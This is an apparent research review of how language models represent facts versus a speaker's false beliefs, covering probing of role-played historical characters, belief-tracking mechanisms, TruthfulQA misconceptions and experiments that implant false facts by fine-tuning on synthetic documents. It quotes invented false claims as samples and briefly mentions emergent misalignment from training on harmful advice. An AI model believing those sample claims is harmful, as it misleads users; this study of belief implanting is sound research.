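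A better test compares false claims that the speaker would believe with false claims that the speaker would reject. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* For example, Charles Darwin in 1882 would probably have accepted that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", the aether being a substance that physicists once thought filled space. The researchers compared such *era-believed* claims with *era-false* claims on similar topics, which are false today and would also have seemed false to Darwin. A probe that detects truth should score both kinds as false, but a probe that detects the character's opinion should score the era-believed claims as true.

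The study covered ten historical figures and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist, with 120 claims of each kind per character. Its main models were Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and Qwen 3 8B, both instruction-tuned. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark, and read the activations at the end of each claim. They produced the characters in several ways:

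- A prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in the character's voice.
- *Open character training* taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a written description of the character, then trained it further on the character's reflections about itself.

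For comparison, they also trained models that show *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here mainly harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on many other subjects.

### Darwin's errors and the model's facts

The probe's scores depend somewhat on who is speaking. Prompting Llama to play a character lowered the scores for every kind of claim, but by different amounts. In one middle layer, they fell by 1.88 for era-false claims, 1.61 for true claims that the character accepted, and 0.91 for era-believed claims. The gap between the character's mistakes and the truths therefore narrowed by 0.70. Sturgeon and colleagues found a relative advantage for era-believed claims in all 15 characters, both when they prompted the model and when they fine-tuned it on the character's voice.

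Part of this shift comes from the historical setting rather than the individual. With 32 biographical facts about the individual, era-believed claims gained 0.88 relative to era-false ones. The gain was 0.67 with facts about other historical characters and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. In Qwen, however, only the matching biography produced a gain.

The researchers measured the changes on a scale where plain falsehoods average 0 and plain truths average 1. The next table shows how far each kind of training moved the false claims towards 1, and how often the models defended such claims when challenged.

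| Training | Rise in score, Llama | Rise in score, Qwen | Claims defended, Llama | Claims defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's voice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 42% |
| Training on harmful advice | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% |

The score changes in the last row are for different claims, ones that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

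In the challenge test, the researchers presented a claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama gave up most of its character's errors, often while staying in character. The same models defended the character's true beliefs 65% of the time and era-false claims only 0.5% of the time, so they were not simply backing down out of politeness, even though the prompt for Darwin described him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. Within each character, the model was also less likely to give up errors with higher probe scores, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

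The most telling evidence for the asymmetric hypothesis comes from claims that are true today but were rejected in the character's era. If role-play replaced the modern account with Darwin's, the probe scores of these truths should fall as those of his errors rise. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant drop with prompting, biographical facts or ordinary fine-tuning. These methods seem to have added some support for the character's errors without reducing support for the facts that contradict them. In Llama, open character training reduced the scores of the rejected truths, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The lower scores appeared only when the researchers retrained the probe on the changed model, but the increase in denials also suggests that support for these truths weakened.

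After fine-tuning, era-believed claims scored 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for truths that the character accepted. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before any character was involved, well above plain falsehoods. The model may represent popular errors of the past as somewhat credible in their own right, as a partly symmetric representation would suggest. Or the probe may respond to plausibility, which Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. However, they found that the direction separating era-believed from era-false claims was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not just detecting what the character would say.

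### An assistant who plays a part

One important difference between the role-play study and a base model predicting a mistaken author is that the study's fine-tuning data contained little that would change how the model represents facts. All 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, including "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?", so few of the answers can have dealt with a particular era's scientific errors. We can't infer from a score increase of 0.05 after such training what would happen in a model trained on thousands of pages of Victorian physics.

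The prompt tells a chat assistant to behave as Darwin and never to mention that it is playing a role. The assistant can still know about DNA even though Darwin does not, so facts that stay readable in this setting might belong to the model's representation of the assistant. When a base model continues a genuine letter from 1882, the most likely author is a Victorian, with no assistant's point of view behind his own. Post-training may also have strengthened the distinction between true and false statements, since developers reward correct answers.

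Where the researchers read the activations matters for the same reason. In the main experiments, each claim appeared in the user's message, before the character had spoken, so the probe measured how the model represented a claim that someone put to Darwin. The results changed little when the researchers placed the claims in the model's own turn. However, this still differs from reading the activations while the model composes its own argument for the aether.

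### What exists for base models

The three main experiments differ in where the errors came from. Mallen and colleagues added them after pre-training, and Halawi and colleagues put them in the prompt, so in both cases the models could learn the correct answers first. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical errors, such as the aether theory, which books and encyclopedias describe at length. The models could have learned these errors alongside modern physics, which removes or at least reduces the advantage of the correct answers, but these models were instruction-tuned. None of the three experiments therefore tests a base model on errors it learned from mistaken people in its training text.

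The results agree most clearly that a model can still represent the correct answer when it gives a false one. Probes recovered the correct answer in Bob's prompts, the logit lens found it in the early layers of base models, and role-play left the scores of modern truths largely intact. It is much less certain that the false account has a lesser status. Showing this would require failing to find the speaker's belief when the speaker is absent, and the middling scores that an ordinary assistant gave to claims believed in the speaker's era, if anything, suggest the opposite.

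Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards the right word after misleading sentences. Their experiment comes closer in one respect, because Llama-3-8B is a base model, trained only on text. But they made up the errors about people's languages, and nobody holds that set of beliefs. GPT-3 scored lower on *TruthfulQA* after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. That result involves real misconceptions, but the scores measure only the model's output.

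The best example with natural mistakes is the chess model Maia-2. When it predicted a weak player's blunder, its activations still contained much of the information about the best move. But those players had no rival theory of chess that the model could have stored.

The comparison between era-believed and era-false claims could be repeated on a base model without any instruction to play a part. A researcher would give the model a passage from a real Victorian physics book, let it continue the argument, and probe for both the modern account of light and the aether theory. The researcher would then need to run the same probes on a modern textbook. If the asymmetric hypothesis is right, the modern account should remain readable in the Victorian passage, while the aether theory should be faint or absent in the textbook. If the model is symmetric, the modern account should be about as readable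 in the Victorian passage as the aether theory is in the textbook, after adjusting for how often each theory appears in the training text.

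## How models separate a character's belief from reality

A text can state a false belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality it is red." A model needs no prior knowledge of Anna or the cup, because the text gives both colours. The colours are also arbitrary, since no theory connects this cup's colour to other facts. If there are four possible colours, recording either one takes two bits. The true colour therefore has neither the advantages that a true account may have in pre-training, such as greater frequency or simplicity, nor the head start that the correct answers have in the experiment with Alice and Bob. If a model still stores the true colour differently from the believed one, it must be treating reality itself as special.

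### Probing for a character's belief

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by telling them stories in which something changes while a character isn't looking. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such stories to the instruction-tuned model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The last sentence states either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. They added a claim such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on individual attention heads to predict whether the claim was true and whether Noor believed it.

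Probes on many heads could detect whether the claim was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads were no better than chance, although those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Belief is harder to compute than truth in these stories, so this difference may not mean that the model represents facts widely and adds beliefs to them. The coworker always swaps the milk, so a head can detect whether the claim is true by matching it to the last milk mentioned. Noor believes "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't. A linear probe can't compute her belief from separate signals for the type of milk and what she saw, so it can succeed only where the model has already combined them.

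The model correctly identified what a character believed in 95% of stories in which she saw the change, but in only 33% of those in which she didn't. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model in a direction that favoured the character's belief over the truth. Accuracy rose to 66% in the stories in which she missed the change and fell to 85% in the others. Steering in random directions made almost no difference, so the model seems to use the information the probes detected.

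The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports further evidence that models represent the true state of affairs more robustly than characters' beliefs. Representations of the all-knowing reader's view were fairly stable, while those of characters' beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not have mattered. The representations of belief improved with model size and instruction tuning, so results from instruction-tuned models may overstate how well base models represent beliefs.

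### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how instruction-tuned models find a character's belief, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. Suppose that Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model appears to work as follows:

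1. It marks each character and object as the first or second in the story (layers 20 to 34).
2. It copies these marks to the drinks, so that "coffee" carries the marks for the second character and the second object (layers 33 to 38).
3. At the end of the question, it looks back for the drink whose marks match Carla and the cup, and retrieves only that drink's position, "second drink".
4. It uses the position to fetch the word "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

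The evidence for the third step comes from a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks. The correct answer to the same question was now "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from this story into the original one. When they copied from the last layers, the model answered "tea". When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer in either story. At those layers, the final token must have carried the position "first drink" and not the drink itself.

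If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, a similar lookup between layers 24 and 31 gives the model access to Carla's actions when it answers for Bob. The model thus uses the believer as part of the address for a lookup, and the mechanism doesn't rank one character's record above another's. However, Bob and Carla handle different containers, so a character who can't see the other is ignorant of the other's actions rather than mistaken about them. A conflict between belief and reality requires two values for the same object, one believed and one real.

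### One representation for two colours

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, created this conflict and studied it mainly in base models. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They altered activations only in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and tested the smallest and largest Qwen models only on their answers. The texts were short and differed as little as possible:

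| Text | Words to complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes the cup is blue. | Anna thinks the cup is | Blue |
| Anna paints the cup blue. Then Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna. | Carol thinks the cup is | Blue |
| Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality it is red. | Anna thinks the cup is | Blue |
| The same text | In fact the cup is | Red |
| Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows that it is red. | Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is | Blue |

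The order of the clauses varied so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. On the texts about what Carol saw, Qwen2.5-3B was much less accurate in one order than in the other, while the 7-billion-parameter models did well in both. Base models needed a few worked examples to answer reliably about both Anna's belief and reality. With those examples, when the question was about Anna, they gave the believed colour in 82% to 100% of cases and the true colour in at most 3%.

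Base Qwen models of every size failed on the last text in the table, usually by giving the true colour. At 7 billion parameters, the base model was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. But the 7- and 14-billion-parameter base models were almost always right when the prompt led them through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. As with negated statements about geography, a base model's wrong answer did not reliably show what it could represent.

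To find where the model keeps the two colours, Steele and colleagues used a method called *distributed alignment search*. It learns a few directions in activation space such that swapping the activations along them between two texts changes the answer in a chosen way. If the columns of $R$ are these directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + RR^\top(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

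where $h$ is the activations for the original text and $h_{\text{donor}}$ those for the other text. Everything outside the chosen directions stays the same.

The researchers trained the first set of directions, for the token that names the colour, to change the answer about Anna's belief, for example from blue to red. These directions worked almost as well on the question about reality, and directions trained on reality also worked for belief, so the model represents the believed and the true colour in largely the same way. Directions trained on stated beliefs also worked for beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character saw.

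Something else must determine which colour the model reports. The next intervention, at the end of the question, shows what:

1. The model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red. The text ends with "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red".
2. The researchers run the model on a separate text that states a belief about another object in a third colour, such as "Ben believes the house is green", and record the activations.
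3. They copy these activations into the last token of the original text, but only along a second set of learned directions.
4. The model completes the original text.

In every test, the swap changed the model's answer from "red" to "blue", the colour that Anna believed. If the swap had carried over a colour, the answer would have been "green". The directions therefore determined whose colour the model reported, but did not supply the colour itself. The reverse swap, from a text about reality, always changed a belief answer to the true colour.

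The directions that select belief are largely separate from those that select reality. In the table, a score of 1 means that directions trained for one purpose worked equally well for the other, and 0 means they did no better than random directions.

| Base model | Colour directions, used for the other question | Belief selector, used to select reality | Reality selector, used to select belief |
|---|---|---|---|
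| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A swap can change an answer through directions that the model doesn't normally use. To rule this out, Steele and colleagues removed the selecting directions while the model processed unaltered texts. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

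The model may still record whether a colour came from the belief or the reality clause, even though the two share a representation of colour. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished the two clauses with perfect accuracy, although it may only have detected nearby words such as "believes". That information lies outside the directions that carry the colour. The texts came from a small set of templates, mostly with the same few colours, but the directions still carried over between belief and reality when the researchers used materials instead. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the selectors also still worked when "reckons" or "is convinced" replaced "believes".

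### Reality as the default

The models store the two colours more evenly than they retrieve them. When the text ended with "The cup is", which mentions neither Anna nor reality, every model gave the true colour in 75% to 100% of cases. This preference may come from the linguistic convention that an unattributed sentence expresses the narrator's own view.

Models also seem to treat belief as one of several alternatives to reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied three base models with about 3 billion parameters, using texts in which an object had one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a hypothetical situation or the past. Directions that selected the colour for one kind of context mostly worked for the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, the average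 effect on the other kinds was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. The selector for a character's belief thus has more in common with the one for a painting than with the one for reality. This asymmetry is modest, and it concerns how the model selects an account, not how it stores the contents.

The colour a model reports can also differ from the colour it uses in reasoning. In another experiment, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering along one set of directions always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. Steering along a different set always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two effects were less separate in Falcon3. Steering a model to report a different colour therefore doesn't guarantee that its conclusions will match.

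### From an assertion to a belief

In most texts, nobody spells out what the author believes, so a model has to infer it from what the author asserts. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses *Moore's paradox* to test whether models make this connection. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but it is absurd to assert, because saying that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet.

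The researchers questioned 12 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, so the results concern models with training beyond text prediction. Like people, the models generally found the paradoxical sentence less sensible than an ordinary one but more sensible than a contradiction. When the speaker was reading the paradoxical sentence aloud rather than asserting it, the models accepted it more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without, so most models were responding to the difference between asserting and reading.

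The models also tended to expect people to assert what they believe, even against the evidence. In one situation, a speaker had good evidence for a claim but believed the opposite, like someone who has seen a glass walkway pass inspection but still believes it is unsafe. Almost all the models considered it possible that the speaker would assert the false belief. A model needs this expectation to predict what a mistaken speaker will say.

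The models were less consistent when they had to infer a speaker's situation from the paradoxical sentence. They often judged a situation possible even though, by their own earlier ratings, the speaker would not say the sentence in it. With reasoning, they did this for 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than working out what a speaker must believe. Their experiments measured only the models' answers, which can't show how a model represents the speaker internally.

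### Facts in the text and facts from training

The model represents the cup's two colours in the same format, which is evidence that it stores facts given in the context symmetrically. This evidence doesn't extend directly to a flat-Earther's essay, where the model would have to retrieve the Earth's shape from its parameters. It may not retrieve that fact at all while the writer is denying it. If it does, it might represent the fact and the writer's claim in the same format, but that wouldn't show how its parameters store the two accounts.

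Learned facts seem harder for models to set aside than the colour of a cup. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports tests in which models such as Claude 3 Opus had to recognise that someone held a factually false belief. They were right about 81% of the time when the believer was a third person, such as James, but only 54% when the user said "I believe". The models tended to check whether the claim was true instead of whether the person believed it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) examines the same tendency with 18 verbs for believing. However, chat models also learn from human feedback that often rewards correcting a user's mistakes, which could explain why they did worst with the user's own beliefs. Base models have had no such training, so these failures don't show that pre-training alone makes learned facts harder to set aside.

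## When falsehoods are learned as facts

When a text says that Anna believes a red cup is blue, a model can attribute the false belief to Anna. But many false claims in training text aren't attributed to anyone. For example, someone who thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may mention it in passing in otherwise accurate writing. The text then gives little sign that the claim is one person's mistake, so the model may store it with the rest of what it has learned about joints.

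### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* tests for such claims with questions that some people would answer falsely, though its results date from 2021 and 2022. Of its 817 questions, 437 remained after a trial on the largest GPT-3, in which those it consistently answered correctly were discarded. The other 380 were added later without a trial. The table shows how GPT-3, a base model, did at four sizes after a prompt of ordinary trivia questions. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false.

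| Parameters | True answers | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The larger models made more false claims, but they gave at least as many answers that were both true and informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Much of the decline in truthfulness thus came from models that had learned enough to answer the question but repeated a popular falsehood.

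Evasive answers explain at most part of the trend. In a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 12% less truthful than the smallest. The choice of questions exaggerated the trend for GPT-3. On the 380 questions that had not been tried on GPT-3, its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 at the smallest size to 0.258 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion. But the score for GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to choose the questions, also fell on this set, from 0.384 to 0.287.

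The creators also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into simple trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions, so the form of the questions did not cause their errors on the originals.

With the careful "Professor Smith" prompt, 58% of the largest GPT-3's answers counted as true, but only 21.4% were both true and informative, compared with 18.2% after the trivia prompt. (Andreas gives a score of about 38% for a generic prompt, well above the 20.4% in the table.) Almost all the improvement came from noncommittal answers. If GPT-3 had stored the facts and treated the misconceptions as careless speakers' errors, one would expect a prompt with a careful speaker to bring out more of the facts. But a careful speaker may also decline to answer despite knowing the answer, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked the facts.

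In three newer model families, however, scores on the multiple-choice version rose again among the largest models. Two had training beyond text prediction. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, and Anthropic's model was trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt asking for honest answers. Without that training, Anthropic's model still got worse with size. The third, Gopher, was a base model, but its developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. This suggests that the trend depends on both model size and how common misconceptions are in the training data.

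Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA call for caution. It pairs one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the wrong ones may be paraphrases of each other. Later tests commonly showed models all the options together, which lets a model do much better than chance by picking the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the question.

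The benchmark's creators responded with a new multiple-choice version with two answers per question. According to *Judging by the cover*, a simple classifier can still separate the true answers from the false ones using six surface features, including word count and the number of negations. A probe trained on these answers might therefore detect style instead of truth. The 2021 results don't have the odd-one-out problem, because the creators scored each answer separately.

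Some labels are also doubtful. An outside checker disagreed with the labels on 7 of 100 sampled questions. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the benchmark's creators acknowledged mistakes but disputed a reader's claim that many questions have bad labels.

### Claims that sound true

A misconception usually sounds plausible, so a model that judges claims by how they sound will accept it even if the model has stored the fact. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested base models on 287 surprising truths, such as "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper", and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", after giving them labelled examples whose truth was obvious. The models switched between tracking truth and tracking plausibility.

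The switching occurred in both model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). It also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so small changes that tipped close decisions don't fully explain it.

Over the same period, the models' accuracy on ten common datasets, including general knowledge questions, stayed stable. The models therefore probably kept the facts in their parameters and changed how they judged claims, rather than repeatedly losing and relearning the facts.

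The paper suggests that general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity with shallow ones the model learned early, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevail. In a small experiment, the researchers stabilised a model's behaviour by selecting its training data, but only on an arithmetic test.

The truth test is also hard to interpret because the right answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception. A checkpoint that had simply become more likely to answer "False" would improve on the misconceptions and get worse on the surprising truths. Accuracy would have to rise on both sets or fall on both to clearly show a change in how the model judges truth. The test also measures only the model's answers, and a probe of its activations might have found the right answer at checkpoints where the model gave the wrong one.

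### False facts added by fine-tuning

Researchers can control how often a falsehood appears and how plausible it is by adding it themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, they had a language model write documents of many kinds, including news articles and textbooks, that took a false claim for granted. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the next-token objective. They did this for 24 claims, one at a time, and measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways:

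- *Generality* is whether the model applies the claim where nobody mentions it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven.
- *Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the claim under challenge. The researchers told it that its recent training contained something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
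- *Internal representation* is whether probes classify the claim as they classify facts from pre-training.

For comparison, the researchers also gave models each claim in a persuasive prompt, without training them on it. Prompted models applied the claims widely but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on the documents kept most claims, except some that contradicted basic knowledge.

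An ordinary truth probe couldn't distinguish these two groups, because in both it mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true because the current prompt supports it, even if the model will soon abandon it.

The researchers designed a stricter test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same kind of training to add 20 false and 20 true claims to one model, and included 20 other topics without such training. They trained probes to separate true from false claims on 59 topics and tested them on the one left out. Because some of the added claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from artificial documents.

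| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All looked like genuine knowledge |
| A plausible event from before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Three of five looked genuine |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The probe detected the falsehood |
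| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probe detected the falsehood |

Detecting a false claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. One of these probes responded partly to features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The artificial documents also contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise.

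The claim about gravity is an example of a brittle belief. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model apparently had both accounts available, and the task determined which one it used. This looks more like a symmetric representation than one account replacing the other.

### When the training text says that a claim is false

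*Believe It or Not* also put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could tell from the notice that the documents were false.

In 2026, other researchers tested much stronger warnings and called the result *negation neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded documents about each claim with several sentences saying that the claim was fabricated. For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with training beyond text prediction. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim and counted how often the answers treated the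 claim as true.

| Training documents | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Documents that also gave the true account | 39.9% |
| Documents that denied the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned a claim made little difference. But when the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead of the training data, the model accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model could understand the warnings in its prompt, but fine-tuning on them didn't teach it to reject the claims.

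A denial inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked much better than the warnings. Labels that marked a claim as fiction, or gave it only a 3% chance of being true, failed as the warnings did. With these labels, a smaller Qwen model's belief in the claims rose from 12% before training to above 97% after.

The researchers tested whether a model could learn to predict the documents without accepting the claim. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on documents about an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, which included warnings throughout. The training data also included answers to 150 questions that did not endorse the claim. The model learned to reject the claim, and it predicted new documents as well as a model trained without those answers. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. They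 conclude that models have a bias towards representing claims as true, but do not explain its origin.

One possible reason is that a model can learn to predict both the warnings in such documents and the story that Sheeran won, without connecting the two. But to predict "did not win", it has to learn the denial as part of the claim.

### Pretending to believe

Instructions to pretend had a much larger effect than warnings. In another experiment in *Believe It or Not*, each training conversation with an assistant followed a prompt that described the false claim and told the model to pretend it was true. Once the researchers removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the claim as true. They suggest that training had changed how the model played a role rather than what it represented as true.

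If so, this would support the idea that a model can keep a mistaken speaker's account apart from the facts. But the prompt also contained the claim, so the model could copy it from there, and storing it would have done little to improve the model's predictions. A brief experiment left out of the paper on negation neglect tested something similar. The user's message described the claim, and the model was not trained to predict that description. This prevented the model from adopting the claim, even though it was still trained on the full document that followed. The claim's presence in the prompt may therefore matter more than the instruction to pretend.

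*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models trained on synthetic documents while the prompt stated the fact each document assumed. After this training, models accepted facts in a prompt more readily than they did with ordinary prompting, but they gave those facts up under repeated challenge more easily than facts learned from documents without such a prompt. Models may store a claim less deeply when they can rely on their context.

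### Repetition, fit and attribution

The cases differ in how often the training text repeats a falsehood, how well the falsehood fits what the model already represents, and whether the text marks it as someone's error.

| Falsehood | Repetition | Fit with other facts | Marked as an error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | High | Usually good | Often not | Base models often repeat them |
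| Plausible claims added by fine-tuning | 40,000 documents | Good | No, or only by a notice | Robust, and some look genuine to probes |
| Added claims that contradict basic knowledge | 40,000 documents | Poor | No, or only by a notice | Often used, but brittle |
| Invented claims with warnings around them | Many documents | Mostly poor | Yes, outside the claim | Models usually assert them |
| Invented claims with denials in the sentence | Many documents | Varied | Yes, inside the claim | Models mostly reject them |

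How well a falsehood fits with what a model has already learned is the best predictor of how deeply the model stores it. The main experiments in *Believe It or Not* used the same number of documents for every claim, so document count can't explain why some claims were robust and others brittle. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. This is consistent with the argument from simplicity, since a falsehood that contradicts little else needs few exceptions.

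Repetition seems to be necessary, at least for claims that contradict what the model has learned. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims benefited from more. Repetition can also overcome implausibility to some extent, since models asserted the invented claims about people such as Sheeran even though most were absurd. But the researchers didn't run the stricter probe on those models, so the claims may have been as easy to detect as the inverse cube law.

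Fit and repetition are hard to separate, however. The claims that fitted best were about events after the original training data ended, so no earlier document contradicted them, whereas claims that fitted badly, such as the inverse cube law, contradicted many documents. A claim's probability before training therefore reflects both its coherence and how often the original training data contradicted it. Krestnikov's small models had no preference between correct answers and equally common coherent errors, which suggests that frequency could account for much of the apparent effect of fit.

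The evidence on attribution is weaker still, because none of these fine-tuning experiments tested a sincere but mistaken speaker whom the model could recognise. A warning that a document is fabricated is unusual in ordinary text, so pre-training may not have taught the models what to do with it. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment had no meaning at first either, but the model learned from the data which one was unreliable. The paper on negation neglect suggests that models might learn to heed warnings if they saw enough examples, although a small attempt to teach this had mixed or negative results.

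Pre-training also mixes a falsehood with many documents that contradict it or place it in a story, which may be why models generally treat Harry Potter as fictional. In an informal test, Kimi K2.5, another model with training beyond text prediction, was trained on documents saying that an earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about that year, it often mentioned the earthquake but described it as something from a film. The documents didn't call the earthquake fiction, so the model had apparently supplied the fictional setting itself. A base model could similarly link a flat-Earther's claims to that kind of writer instead of treating them as facts, if it had learned to recognise such writers. This would be harder with a misconception shared by otherwise reliable people, because they aren't a distinct kind of writer to link it to.
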